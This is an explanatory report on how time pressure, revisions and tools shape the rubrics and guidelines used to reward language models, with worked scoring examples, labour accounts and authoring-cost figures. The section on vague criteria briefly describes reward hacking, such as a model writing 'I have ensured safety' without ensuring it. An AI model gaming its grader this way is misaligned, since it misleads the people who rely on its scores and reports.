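# How the workload of rubric and guideline authors shapes what AI systems learn

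## What these authors write and how it reaches the model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained in two stages. In pre-training, a lab (a company that develops AI models) trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In post-training, the lab adjusts how the model behaves, including whether it follows instructions, how it handles a medical question, and when it declines to answer. For this, the lab needs some account of what a good answer is, and people write much of it. These authors work for the lab or for a vendor, a company that recruits and manages them and sells their work to labs.

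These authors mainly write annotation guidelines and rubrics, both of which are called specifications. An annotation guideline gives written instructions to labellers, the people who judge or mark data. A rubric lists criteria for grading answers to one prompt or one kind of task. An answer either meets or fails each criterion, which is usually worth points.

Guidelines and rubrics both reach the model through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, each answer gets a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes answers with high rewards more likely. They differ in how the reward is produced. People apply a guideline when they judge answers, and their judgements are used to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how good people would find an answer. A rubric goes to a grader, usually another language model, whose score is the reward.

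### The guideline route

InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, is the standard example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI hired 40 contractors after a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers, which went into a training set of about 13,000 prompts, and ranked the outputs of existing models for another 33,000. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Nobody consults the contractors' instructions during that last step, so they can affect it only through the rankings. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

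Labs still write guidelines for human feedback. In *Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI said it intended the spec, its public account of how its models should behave, as guidelines for researchers and trainers working on human feedback. It also planned to explore how far models could learn from the document directly, without labellers as intermediaries.

When human labellers apply a guideline, their own judgement can reduce the harm done by a mistake in it. Suppose a guideline for medical questions doesn't mention dosing advice. Some labellers will mark down an answer that recommends a dose and others will let it pass, and the reward model will probably learn a weak preference somewhere between the two.

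### Why labs turned to rubrics

In mathematics and programming, a lab can often score a model's answers without human judgement. A program compares the answer with the known solution, or runs the code against tests, and the result is the reward. Most professional work cannot be checked this way, because no program can establish that medical advice is sound or that a market analysis is good.

Reward models trained on preferences were the usual substitute for automatic checks. According to Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, these models tend to reward surface features such as length and formatting, and they need large volumes of comparisons. They instead break "a good answer" into yes-or-no questions that a grader answers one at a time. Mathematically, this generalises the automatic check, which amounts to a rubric with a single criterion. The paper comes from Scale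 AI, a vendor with a commercial interest in the method, but labs have moved the same way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes dropping conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. The lab instead prepared rubric-guided training data and had the model under training grade its own answers, using reinforcement learning to improve its grading too. The lab reports needing only a minimal set of human annotations. If so, each document that people do write affects more of the model's behaviour.

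It is hard to tell how common this is across the industry. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, find rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but note that labs often document the practice only in part.

### How a rubric becomes a number

The usual formula divides the points that an answer earns by the total of the positive points, and does not let the result fall below zero:

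score = max(0, points for positive criteria met − points for penalties met) ÷ total positive points

*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that summarise clinical evidence, takes this version from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

In an invented example, a user asks whether it is all right to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. The author writes four criteria, three that add points and one that deducts them, and the grader applies them to three answers.

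| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the interaction risk | +5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tells the user to ask a pharmacist or doctor | +3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Is short and plain | +2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Recommends a dose without asking about kidney disease | −4 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Points earned | | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Score (divided by 10) | | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Because the formula sets a floor of zero, very bad answers can receive the same score. A short, plain answer that recommends a dose and does nothing else earns 2 − 4 = −2 points, which the formula raises to zero. A long, muddled answer that meets no criterion also scores zero, so training does not favor either one.

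The model learns from how these scores compare with each other. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, the model generated 16 answers to each prompt, the grader scored them all, and an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) updated the model. GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average and makes above-average answers more likely. The average for answers A, B and C is about 0.63, so training encourages A, which scored well above that, and slightly discourages C, which scored 0.6.

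Suppose the author never thought of kidney disease and left out the last line. A and C both score 1.0, B scores 0.7, and the average is 0.9. Answer C has moved from just below the average to above it, so training now makes unprompted dosing advice more likely rather than less. A careful labeller working from guidelines might have caught the problem, but a grader that sticks to the listed criteria will not.

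Even the way a rubric handles penalties affects the scores. Gunjal and colleagues phrase their "pitfall" criteria positively, so that an answer gains points for avoiding a mistake. If the ibuprofen author did the same, with +4 for not recommending a dose unasked, the positive total would rise to 14. A would still score 1.0, but C would rise from 0.6 to 0.71 and B from 0.3 to 0.5. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents an open-source grading framework, treats negative points as deductions, and the score on a rubric made up only of penalties starts at 1 and falls. In some systems, the grader sees the whole rubric and gives one overall mark without adding up points. Gunjal and colleagues also tested this variant.

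### Who does what

In commercial work, lab staff decide what the model should get better at and send a request to a vendor. The vendor's managers turn the request into instructions and tasks. Authors write the specifications, and reviewers check them and send back the ones that fall short. Then labellers apply the guidelines and graders apply the rubrics.

The work can be divided into narrow tasks. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for a feature in The Verge and found that some people wrote rubrics, others graded those rubrics, and others wrote the ideal answer that a rubric implies. Managers referred to the lab only as "the client", so an author who was unsure what the lab meant had no direct way to ask. Contact with a reviewer can be awkward too. Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter who took such jobs in early 2026, recalled in an essay excerpted by Longreads typing rubrics into an Airtable,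 an online database, and waiting in line on a 24-hour Zoom call to discuss a task with a reviewer.

Research projects have fewer steps between the rubric author and the model, and they describe those steps in more detail. For *ARISE-RL* (2026), a project on training AI agents, six in-house experts wrote the rubrics, three for travel planning and three for research and academic writing. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, the author drafts each rubric and a physician reviews it. If the physician comments without supplying new wording, the author revises the rubric and the physician confirms the change. The first published results used the draft rubrics, before the review was finished.

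Rubric authors follow guidelines too. The *ARISE-RL* experts had a bilingual handbook covering the task background, the scoring scale and the rules for a valid criterion. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of how well models answer questions about pancreatic cancer, gave its rubric designers a page of rules. Each line could add or subtract up to 10 points, credit was to be full or none wherever possible, and every criterion had to be a complete sentence. A gap in guidelines like these can be repeated in every rubric that follows them.

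### What can go wrong in the text

A specification fault is an omission, vague wording, a contradiction or an error in a specification. The ibuprofen rubric can illustrate each one, with factual errors and weighting errors listed separately because they do different kinds of damage.

| Fault | In the ibuprofen rubric | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No line on dosing advice | C scores as well as A |
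| Vague wording | "Short and plain", with no limit on length | Each grader settles the limit for itself |
| Contradiction | A new line rewards a full list of the affected tablets | An answer gains that line by losing "short" |
| Error of fact | A line rewards calling the combination safe for everyone | A correct answer loses points |
| Error of weight | The penalty is −1 instead of −4 | C scores 0.9 |

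A second weakness of "short and plain" is that it combines two tests. An answer can be short but full of jargon, and the author has left no rule for grading such an answer. For this reason, the *ARISE-RL* handbook required every criterion to be a single assertion that a reader can verify independently.

Shan and Shao distinguish two kinds of vagueness. One is ambiguity, where a word such as "helpfulness" changes meaning with the user's situation, and the other is underspecification, where a criterion specifies what to assess but not how. They regard these as the main opportunities for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the author did not intend. A model might add the sentence "I have ensured safety" without having done anything to ensure it. They present this claim as their synthesis of the literature, and it is less firmly established than the general finding that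 models over-optimise whatever reward they get.

Evidence on which faults are most common is thin, and little of it concerns human authors. *RUBAS* (2026), a project on training AI agents to act safely, compared rubrics that people had revised with rubrics that three AI models had generated, across 200 training examples. The human-revised rubrics were generally stricter, which suggests that the revisers mostly tightened criteria in the models' drafts that were too permissive or left too much unsaid. *GAPS* (2025), a medical benchmark, does criticize human authors, objecting that the HealthBench physicians weighted their criteria without a transparent reason and that different items may follow different standards. *GAPS* promotes automatically generated rubrics as the remedy, so its criticism supports its own method, but the point about weights is hard to dismiss because the scoring formula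 cannot show that a criterion weighted −4 should have been weighted −8.

Some bad scores come from the grader rather than the rubric's author. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a reliable reward also depends on the grader applying the rubric correctly, and mid-sized models often struggle with complicated instructions. Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often a grader agreed with human markers on whether students' chemistry answers met each line of an exam rubric. Across 819 decisions, the grader and the markers agreed 78% of the time, or 81% once the grader had seen five worked examples.

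In a second test, two graders applied rubrics written by experienced AI researchers to long research reports. They agreed on 78.5% of the criteria, which is only moderate agreement after correction for chance. They differed on about 28% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 14 to 15% of the criteria about listing items or depth of coverage. Criteria that ask for judgement probably leave more to the grader, but they may also be harder to apply however well they are worded. A lab cannot tell from the score alone whether the rubric's author or the grader is at fault.

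### What counts as workload

An author's workload has three parts: the time available per item, the number of revisions, and the tools provided.

Time per item is the time between opening a task and submitting the finished rubric or guideline, and vendors influence it through pay and deadlines. Authors have a fair amount to write in that time. The rubrics in Rao and Callison-Burch's second test averaged 14 criteria per question, each with its own wording and weight.

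Revisions are the rounds in which an author reworks the same document. An author can revise because a reviewer returned the document, the lab changed its request, or reading some answers made the author reconsider. Revisions are worth counting separately from hours because two authors who each spend four hours on a rubric may produce different documents if one works in a single sitting and the other in five rounds under changing instructions.

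Tools include everything the author has to work with besides the task itself, such as the *ARISE-RL* handbook. *EvidenceAgentBench* has a validator, a program that rejects a rubric if its points or structure depart from the template. *PanCanBench* supplied several AI-generated answers to each question so that designers could test their criteria. A tool can shorten or lengthen the time an item takes. Sample answers take time to read, but an author who can see answer C is much more likely to notice that the rubric needs a line about kidney disease.

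## How the authors' work is organised

Vendors set the deadlines, instructions and tools for the authors they hire, and labs do the same for their own staff. The vendors' practices are better documented. Most of the accounts come from journalists, because confidentiality agreements stop the workers from describing their jobs openly. The fullest account is Josh Dzieza's feature, which The Verge and New York Magazine published in March 2026. Some of the workers he interviewed wrote rubrics, some only labelled data, and the article doesn't make clear which of these a few others did. Most of the interviewees asked him to use pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

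### Joining a project

Katya, one of those workers, had worked as a freelance journalist and then in content marketing. Mercor, a San Francisco vendor whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, had an AI recruiter interview her on camera and then offered her a contract. She had to install monitoring software before starting. On her first project, hundreds of people were writing prompts, an ideal answer to each prompt, and a rubric, which is a detailed checklist of what made that answer ideal. Each task took several hours. Katya enjoyed the work and thought the pay was very good. "It was like having a real job," she told Dzieza. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later.

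Her second project was labelling, which involved judging chatbot conversations. The offer came at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later. There was never enough work for everyone. Managers would announce that tasks were coming in half an hour, and the workers would all drop what they were doing and work as fast as they could until the tasks ran out.

People like Katya are usually independent contractors, so in the United States the vendor owes them no overtime, paid leave or unemployment benefits. Mercor has about 300 full-time employees and about 30,000 contractors a week, according to screenwriter Fowler's WIRED essay *I Work in Hollywood* (2026). A vendor using this model has a pool of people who will start at short notice, and pays them nothing while they wait.

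Advertised pay varies widely. Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). When Fowler searched listings in early 2026, experts could often expect $50 an hour, down from $150 in early 2025, and entry-level work paid as little as $16. Mercor puts the average on its platform at $105 an hour.

An hourly rate is a poor guide to income when the hours are uncertain. Fowler's first contract, a labelling job at $52 an hour, was meant to last two months at 20 hours a week, which would have paid more than $8,000. She worked about 10 hours a week for two weeks and earned roughly $1,000 before the project ended without notice.

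Some people do well out of the work. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. Workers who joined Mercor while it was recruiting heavily in 2025 said that it treated them well, paid more than its rivals and gave them human supervisors who could answer questions. Fowler's favourite job, writing shopping prompts, lasted a week. It earned her more in three days than a month of teaching three hours a day at a university.

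### The batch cycle

The stops and starts come largely from how labs buy data. People across the industry described the same pattern to Dzieza:

1. A lab finds that its model is weak in a subject, such as chemistry, and orders data from a vendor.
2. The vendor finds chemists, who complete tasks until there are enough for a batch.
3. The vendor delivers the batch and pauses the project while the lab sees how the data affect the model.
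4. The lab orders more, but asks for a slightly different kind of data.
5. The new instructions make each task take longer, so the cost estimate that the vendor gave the lab is now too low.
6. The vendor cuts pay or tries to make people work faster.
7. The vendor delivers the new batch and pauses the project again. The lab may change its request once more, move to another vendor, or decide that it has enough.

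Prices reported by Barber and Denain help explain why the sixth step follows from the fifth. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, they interviewed 18 people at labs and at startups that build training tasks. Each task consists of a prompt and a way of grading the answer, such as a rubric. Several interviewees said a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000.

Suppose a vendor agrees to supply rubrics at $600 each. It expects an author to need five hours at $80 an hour, leaving $200 for reviewers, managers and profit. The lab then changes its request, and the work takes eight hours. These numbers are invented but fall within the range the interviewees gave.

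| | Original plan | After the change | Vendor cuts pay | Vendor cuts time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours the work needs | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Hours paid | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Pay per hour | $80 | $80 | $50 | $80 |
| Cost of the author | $400 | $640 | $400 | $400 |
| Left from $600 | $200 | −$40 | $200 | $200 |

The vendor could also ask the lab for more money, but that is hard when about half a dozen labs award most of the large contracts and other vendors are bidding for them. A worker on Google projects said in the union survey described below that a manager had ordered his team to get their times down because the company had not yet won the contract. That worker was a labeller, but vendors bid for rubric work too.

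The new request is often harder than the old one, partly because of how models learn. GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's average, so a model learns nothing from a prompt if all its answers get the same score. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model usually failed but could already do at least 2 or 3% of the time. One suggested dropping a task once the model succeeded about 70% of the time. As the model improves, old tasks stop being useful and the lab needs harder ones.

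Rubric authors must find a request that the current model fails at before they can write criteria for it. Workers call these requests "stumpers". A linguist who had written rubrics for a year told Dzieza that stumpers became much harder to find in late 2025, because the model could locate the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he tried. His output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best. The same happened to everyone else on the project, which then closed. He was probably working about as fast as before, but a manager who looked only at completed rubrics would have thought he had slowed by at least two-thirds.

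Vendors often get little warning of these changes themselves. A senior employee at a large data company said that labs sometimes don't know what data they need and are sometimes comparing prices. The employee said that labs keep vendors uninformed, so vendors do the same to their workers.

### Less time for the same task

Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke to said that as projects went on, demands rose while the time allowed and pay fell. The cases he describes in most detail come from different kinds of work.

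| Worker | Work | Role | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail expert | Stumpers about inventory dashboards | Writes prompts, probably also rubrics | Target time per task fell from 8 hours to 5, then to 3.5 |
| Katya, third project | Rubrics and stumpers | Author | Harder tasks in the same time, for $8 an hour less |
| Mimi, a screenwriter | Not specified | Unclear | More requirements and less time |
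| Lindsay, an illustrator | Tagging Instagram videos | Labeller | Pay for the same job fell from $21 an hour to $16 |

The retail expert's time target was cut by 56%, even though she had to find weaknesses in models that were improving. She coped by switching off the monitoring software and asking chatbots for help, which vendors forbid. A shorter target can be reasonable if people get faster with practice, and some of the first estimates may have been generous. Katya's case is clearer evidence about authors, because her third project was almost identical to her first, except that she had to defeat the model as well as write the rubric in the same amount of time.

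People who miss target times can lose their jobs. Chris, a television producer who worked for Mercor, saw colleagues post that they had gone over the target on a difficult task and hoped it would be all right, and the next day they were gone. As deadlines approached, managers threatened to remove anyone who worked too slowly. Chris's assignments included an entire science-fiction screenplay, but Dzieza doesn't say whether Chris wrote rubrics.

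### Monitoring and unpaid hours

Mercor tracked Chris's work to the second with a program called Insightful, which recorded what he did on his computer. The company could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive, and if he stopped typing for a few minutes, he got a message asking whether he had been working. Vendors say they need such software to count hours accurately and to catch people using AI. It suits video tagging, which requires constant clicking, better than rubric writing, where an author may stop typing for ten minutes to decide whether two criteria overlap.

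Chris began turning the program off while he read the instructions, so that the reading wouldn't count against his target. If he ran over, he stopped the timer and finished the task without pay. Unrecorded hours may also distort the vendor's planning. If an author spends seven hours on a rubric but records five, a manager may base the next target on five. Dzieza doesn't report how vendors calculate targets, so this is a guess, but it is a reason to be careful with authoring times taken from a vendor's timer.

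Unpaid hours are common in labelling as well. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which platform workers in the Global South reported working 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them unpaid. A report from the German development agency GIZ (2026) draws on more than 35 expert interviews about data work and content moderation. It links digital monitoring to lower labour costs for businesses and to strain and uncertainty for workers. Neither the study's figures nor the interviews are specific to people who write specifications.

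Platforms can dismiss authors as abruptly as they recruit them. Between February and April 2026, platforms hired and dismissed Fowler on seven projects. On the project where she was writing rubrics, the interface disappeared and she lost access to the shared documents, with no explanation. An author dismissed this way can't finish a draft or tell a successor which criteria still need work.

Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that this is project-based contract work, which can be extended, paused or ended at any time as the client's needs change. She said many complaints came from people expecting a full-time job. The company told Fowler that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". In the six months before Dzieza's feature appeared, workers filed three class actions arguing that Mercor controls its contractors so closely that it should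 treat them as employees.

### Contradictory instructions and a secret client

Lawyers, designers, writers and scientists complained to Dzieza that inexperienced managers gave them contradictory instructions. Many managers at Mercor were in their twenties and had never worked in the fields they supervised. When Chris asked for guidance, he might get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment". He objected that people who used their judgment and got it wrong lost their jobs.

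Fowler had the opposite experience on her first labelling job. She judged chatbot conversations against a long guideline, and her managers wanted her to justify each score by copying phrases from it word for word. On a later job she captioned videos, and reviewers marked her work from 1 to 5 and sent back corrections such as changing "red" to "maroon". She came to see the scoring rubric as vague and constantly changing. She was working to someone else's specification in both jobs, so we learn more from her account about how labellers experience unclear instructions than about how their authors produced them.

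Rubric authors depend on instructions too, and secrecy makes it harder for them to fill gaps in those instructions. Workers who discover which lab they are writing for are not allowed to tell anyone, including colleagues. One Mercor agreement let them describe their work only in general terms, such as providing expertise in a field "to improve models for a top AI lab". Workers were so worried about breaking these rules that they invented new codenames in public forums for projects that already had codenames.

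A rubric author may want to know whether a medical chatbot is for patients or doctors, because "short and plain" is a sensible criterion for patients but possibly a harmful one for doctors. If the author can't find out from the instructions or the manager, they have to guess, and hundreds of colleagues may guess differently.

The secrecy also affects pay, because authors can't show their rubrics to other employers. Matthew McMullen, an executive with about a decade in the data business, told Dzieza that labs benefit when people can't use their experience to bargain.

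In smaller arrangements, authors can deal directly with the client. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes Bettina Blass, a German journalist who spent a year and a half writing rules for a startup's editing tool. The tool turned press releases and police notices into news articles, and she had to spell out conventions that journalists take for granted, such as putting the most important facts first. Her rules were prompts rather than training rubrics, but writing them was comparable work. She knew what the product was for and stayed long enough to learn its failings. The work usually paid less than her journalism.

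### How common the pressure is

Dzieza's interviews show that these practices exist, but not how widespread they are. The closest thing to a count comes from the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which is part of the Communications Workers of America. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them.

Most respondents appear to have been labellers, with titles such as search quality rater and AI trainer. The most common employers were Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Median pay was $15 an hour, well below what vendors advertise to expert authors. The organisers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. The union was also campaigning for better conditions at some of the same companies.

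| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Must meet an average estimated time for each task | 69% |
| Of those, feel that it is often too short for accurate work | More than half |
| Skip or pass on tasks at least occasionally because time is too short | More than 60% |
| Do so frequently every week | 33% |
| Find the standards for keeping the job completely clear | 14% |
| Find them somewhat unclear | 50% |
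| Find them very unclear | 36% |
| Receive no pay for training time | 26% |

Even allowing for self-selection, 86% is a large share of respondents to be unsure how their employer judges them. The interviews suggest one reason. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that didn't cover the range of chatbot answers they had to rate each day.

Two of the survey's accounts bear more directly on authors. A former worker for Outlier, a platform that also supplies AI trainers, had two hours to make a model misbehave and was paid nothing if the attempt failed. This is similar to writing stumpers, and the worker bears all the risk that the model will be too strong. A fact checker in Florida complained that instructions often seemed thrown together and went through three or four revisions in quick succession, wasting hundreds of hours of work. The fact checker guessed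 that poor instructions caused 75% of all poor or unusable work. Nobody measured that figure, and labellers have an obvious reason to blame the instructions. But the fact checker saw the repeated revisions first-hand, and they suggest that the people writing those guidelines were also working in a hurry or under changing orders.

Vendors can organise the work differently. In 2024, contractors who work on Google Help for the vendor Accenture won a union contract that guarantees 30 days' notice of layoffs and bans software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements. Writing help pages is different from writing training specifications, but both involve producing clear instructions for a client.

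### The view from the buyers and managers

Barber and Denain interviewed people who ran startups, built training tasks or worked at labs, none of whom spoke as a contract author. Several thought supervising experts was a bigger problem than finding them. One founder said the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more tasks, because finding experts "isn't that hard, but managing them and doing quality control is hard". A researcher at a newer lab said it was hard to motivate contractors and make sure they weren't simply using language models.

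The managers' and workers' complaints may have a common cause. A manager who doubts that contractors are doing the work themselves has a reason to install monitoring software. The monitoring and short targets then tempt people such as the retail expert to use a chatbot, which justifies more monitoring. Neither set of interviews can establish how often this happens.

Interviewees' top priority was preventing reward hacking, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a task for it. Engineers do some of that work, particularly when the task involves software, but with a written rubric somebody also has to read the answers that scored well and close the loopholes. An author whose time has fallen from eight hours to three and a half has fewer chances to do this.

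Cutting the author's time may cost the lab more than it saves. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during reinforcement learning. In the invented example above, three more hours of the author's time would cost $240, a tenth as much. If those hours kept the lab from training on a faulty rubric even one time in ten, the savings would roughly cover their cost. However, the vendor pays for the hours, while the lab pays for the computing. The comparison is also rough, because computing costs vary widely and Mechanize has an interest in persuading labs that good tasks are worth the price.

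One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" of this work as labs built their own data teams. Working in-house avoids the vendor's margin and keeps training priorities confidential. It should also make it easier for rubric authors to find out what the lab wants, since the lab no longer has to hide its identity from them.

### Authors inside labs

The best-known specifications written by lab staff are long public documents about a model's general behaviour. Writing them involves a very different workload from writing vendor rubrics. A contractor may write several rubrics a week and never see them again, while lab staff work on one document over months or years and are usually credited by name.

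Anthropic's constitution describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people by name, with Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, along with several Claude models and "many other contributors". Colleagues and outside reviewers also gave feedback. The document is about 20,000 words long, according to the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), in which Askell discussed how Anthropic uses it in training.

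Anthropic was using a version of Claude's constitution before it published one. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison says that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its own values in late 2025. Askell soon confirmed that the document was part of the model's training, and Anthropic published the official text on January 21, 2026. The authors therefore had a usable draft by late 2025, but it isn't clear from these dates when they began or how many drafts they wrote.

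The first public draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, in May 2024, also drew on internal documentation that OpenAI already used, along with its research and experience in designing model behaviour. According to a summary of an OpenAI Podcast episode, Joanne Jang and John Schulman started the project that year. By March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described it as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

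The spec has changed so often that OpenAI stopped announcing every update in a blog post. It planned instead to publish new versions regularly in an online repository, and it invited public comments. Outsiders can compare those versions to see how the text has changed, but a revision may reflect an afternoon's correction or months of argument among staff.

These authors can also talk about their work, whereas a contractor writing rubrics for the same company could lose the job for naming the company. Joe Carlsmith (2026) named his employer in a talk at Yale Law School about writing AI constitutions. He said he was one of the document's authors and made clear that he was speaking only for himself.

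Very little is public about how many hours lab staff spend on these documents, what other work they do alongside them, or how often a model's release date forces them to stop revising. Secure jobs and outside reviewers do not guarantee them plenty of time. The named authors are a small and senior group. Labs employ other people to write everyday rubrics and labelling guidelines, and even less is known about those people's workload.

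## How long a rubric takes to write, and what it costs

Labs and vendors rarely publish how long their authors spend on a rubric. Most available figures come from research teams that built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Benchmark rubrics resemble training rubrics, but their authors may get more time because anyone can inspect a public benchmark and find its faults.

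### A clinical study that counted the hours

The most detailed figures come from Canvas Medical, which makes medical records software. Its product Hyperscribe listens to an appointment and drafts updates to the patient's chart. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how 20 clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, 736 of them from real appointments.

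Two clinicians worked on each case independently. Each read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes that Hyperscribe had drafted, and picked the best and the worst. They then wrote weighted criteria, usually about five, from scratch or from a starter rubric. A grader applied the new rubric three times to each of the two notes. The rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest. For example, a rubric that gave the best note 80, 85 and 90 and the worst note 60, 70 and 82 would fail because 80 is lower than 82.

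The clinicians logged 919 hours over five months, including training, and produced 3,108 rubrics that passed. That is 17.7 minutes per rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. The average varies a lot depending on which rubrics are counted.

| Rubrics counted | Number | Minutes each | Cost each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that the clinicians wrote | 5,797 | 9.5 | $16 |
| Those that passed the test | 3,108 | 17.7 | $29.50 |
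| Those in the final benchmark | 1,646 | 33.5 | $56 |

The final benchmark has two rubrics per case. A lab with no use for the extra rubrics would have paid about $56 for each one it kept.

In a survey afterwards, the clinicians reported spending a median of 18 minutes per case (range 5 to 30). At that rate, writing the 1,646 final rubrics would have taken about 494 hours, just over half the hours they logged. Training and failed attempts probably account for much of the difference, but people may also underestimate how long such work takes.

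Half of the clinicians said their time per case stayed the same throughout the project, and half said it fell. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, gives more of their answers. Long mental-health conversations and cancer cases with complicated treatment took longer. Treatment plans were hard to turn into criteria, and one clinician found that rubrics "tended to be very generic" as a result. Some cases were awkward because the best and worst notes barely differed, yet the rubric had to separate their scores to pass.

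The speedup can be clearer among people who apply rubrics than among those who write them. The markers for *Exposía* (2026), a collection of student research proposals and reviews, needed two to four hours for a full review early in the semester and one to two hours later. But they reused the same rubrics, while the clinicians worked out new criteria for every case. A manager who shortened everyone's target time, as some vendors do, would have misjudged half of these clinicians.

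### The two-cent alternative

Shah and colleagues also had o3, an OpenAI model, write one rubric for each of the 823 cases. These rubrics cost about $14 in total, or $0.02 each, while a clinician's rubric cost more than 1,000 times as much.

The two prices cover different amounts of work. The clinicians' time includes training, ranking the notes and rewriting rubrics that failed the test. The o3 rubrics didn't have to pass it, and the $14 doesn't include anyone's time to check them.

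To compare the results, the researchers had seven successive versions of Hyperscribe write 10 notes for every case, and ranked the notes by their scores on each rubric. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of notes two rankings put in the same order. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones. Ten notes make 45 pairs, so without ties, a tau of 0.55 means that the rankings agree on about 35 of them.

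| Hyperscribe version | Median score | Tau, two clinicians | Tau, clinician and o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2. Revised prompts | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3. Structured parameters | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4. Detection by section | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5. Newer models | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6. Cheaper models for simple steps | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7. Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

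For the last three versions, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. Much of the change came from the clinicians' rubrics, which agreed with each other less often once most notes scored close to 100% and tiny differences decided their order.

Shah and colleagues argue that this cannot be the whole explanation, because agreement between clinicians and o3 rose slightly over the same period. They attribute the rest to improvement in the model's rubrics. That is hard to accept, because o3 wrote its rubrics only once and the study used the same 823 for all seven versions. The notes did change, perhaps in ways that o3's criteria captured better.

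The first four versions are probably the better guide for training, because reinforcement learning needs answers that differ in quality. When the notes differed more, the clinicians agreed with each other clearly more than with o3. Canvas Medical paid for the study and employed or contracted several of its authors, so a test on another company's product would be useful.

### Figures from other projects

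Rubrics for harder tasks take far longer to write. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce published machine-learning research, which takes a human expert at least several days. Two engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues at OpenAI reviewed it several times, and one of the original researchers then checked it. On average, a rubric and its notes took "many tens of hours".

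In other projects, rubric authors also had to invent the task. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) recruited 38 people with expertise in physics, chemistry, finance or consulting. These experts spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, including writing the question and the rubric and scoring three answers. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 2,800 hours for 101 research questions and their rubrics, but does not give separate figures for the two.

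Some teams use software to write first drafts and people to correct them. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of agents that search the web, took at least 1,000 hours, even though a model drafted the grading scripts. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing the criteria for DeepResearchBench II, a test of long research reports. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of PowerPoint skills, six experts needed about 150 hours to revise a model's drafts.

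Two of the largest rubric collections have no published figure for how many hours they took to write. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks and rubrics written by 182 legal and finance professionals. HealthBench involved 262 physicians, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026).

In the table below, the times per rubric and per criterion mostly come from dividing the reported hours by the output.

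| Project | Authors | Rubrics | Criteria | Hours | Time per rubric | Time per criterion | Review included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 20 | 3,108 | About 5 each | 919 | 18 min | 3.5 min | Automatic test only |
| DeepResearchBench II | Not given | 132 | 9,430 | 400+ | 3 h | 2.5 min | Review only |
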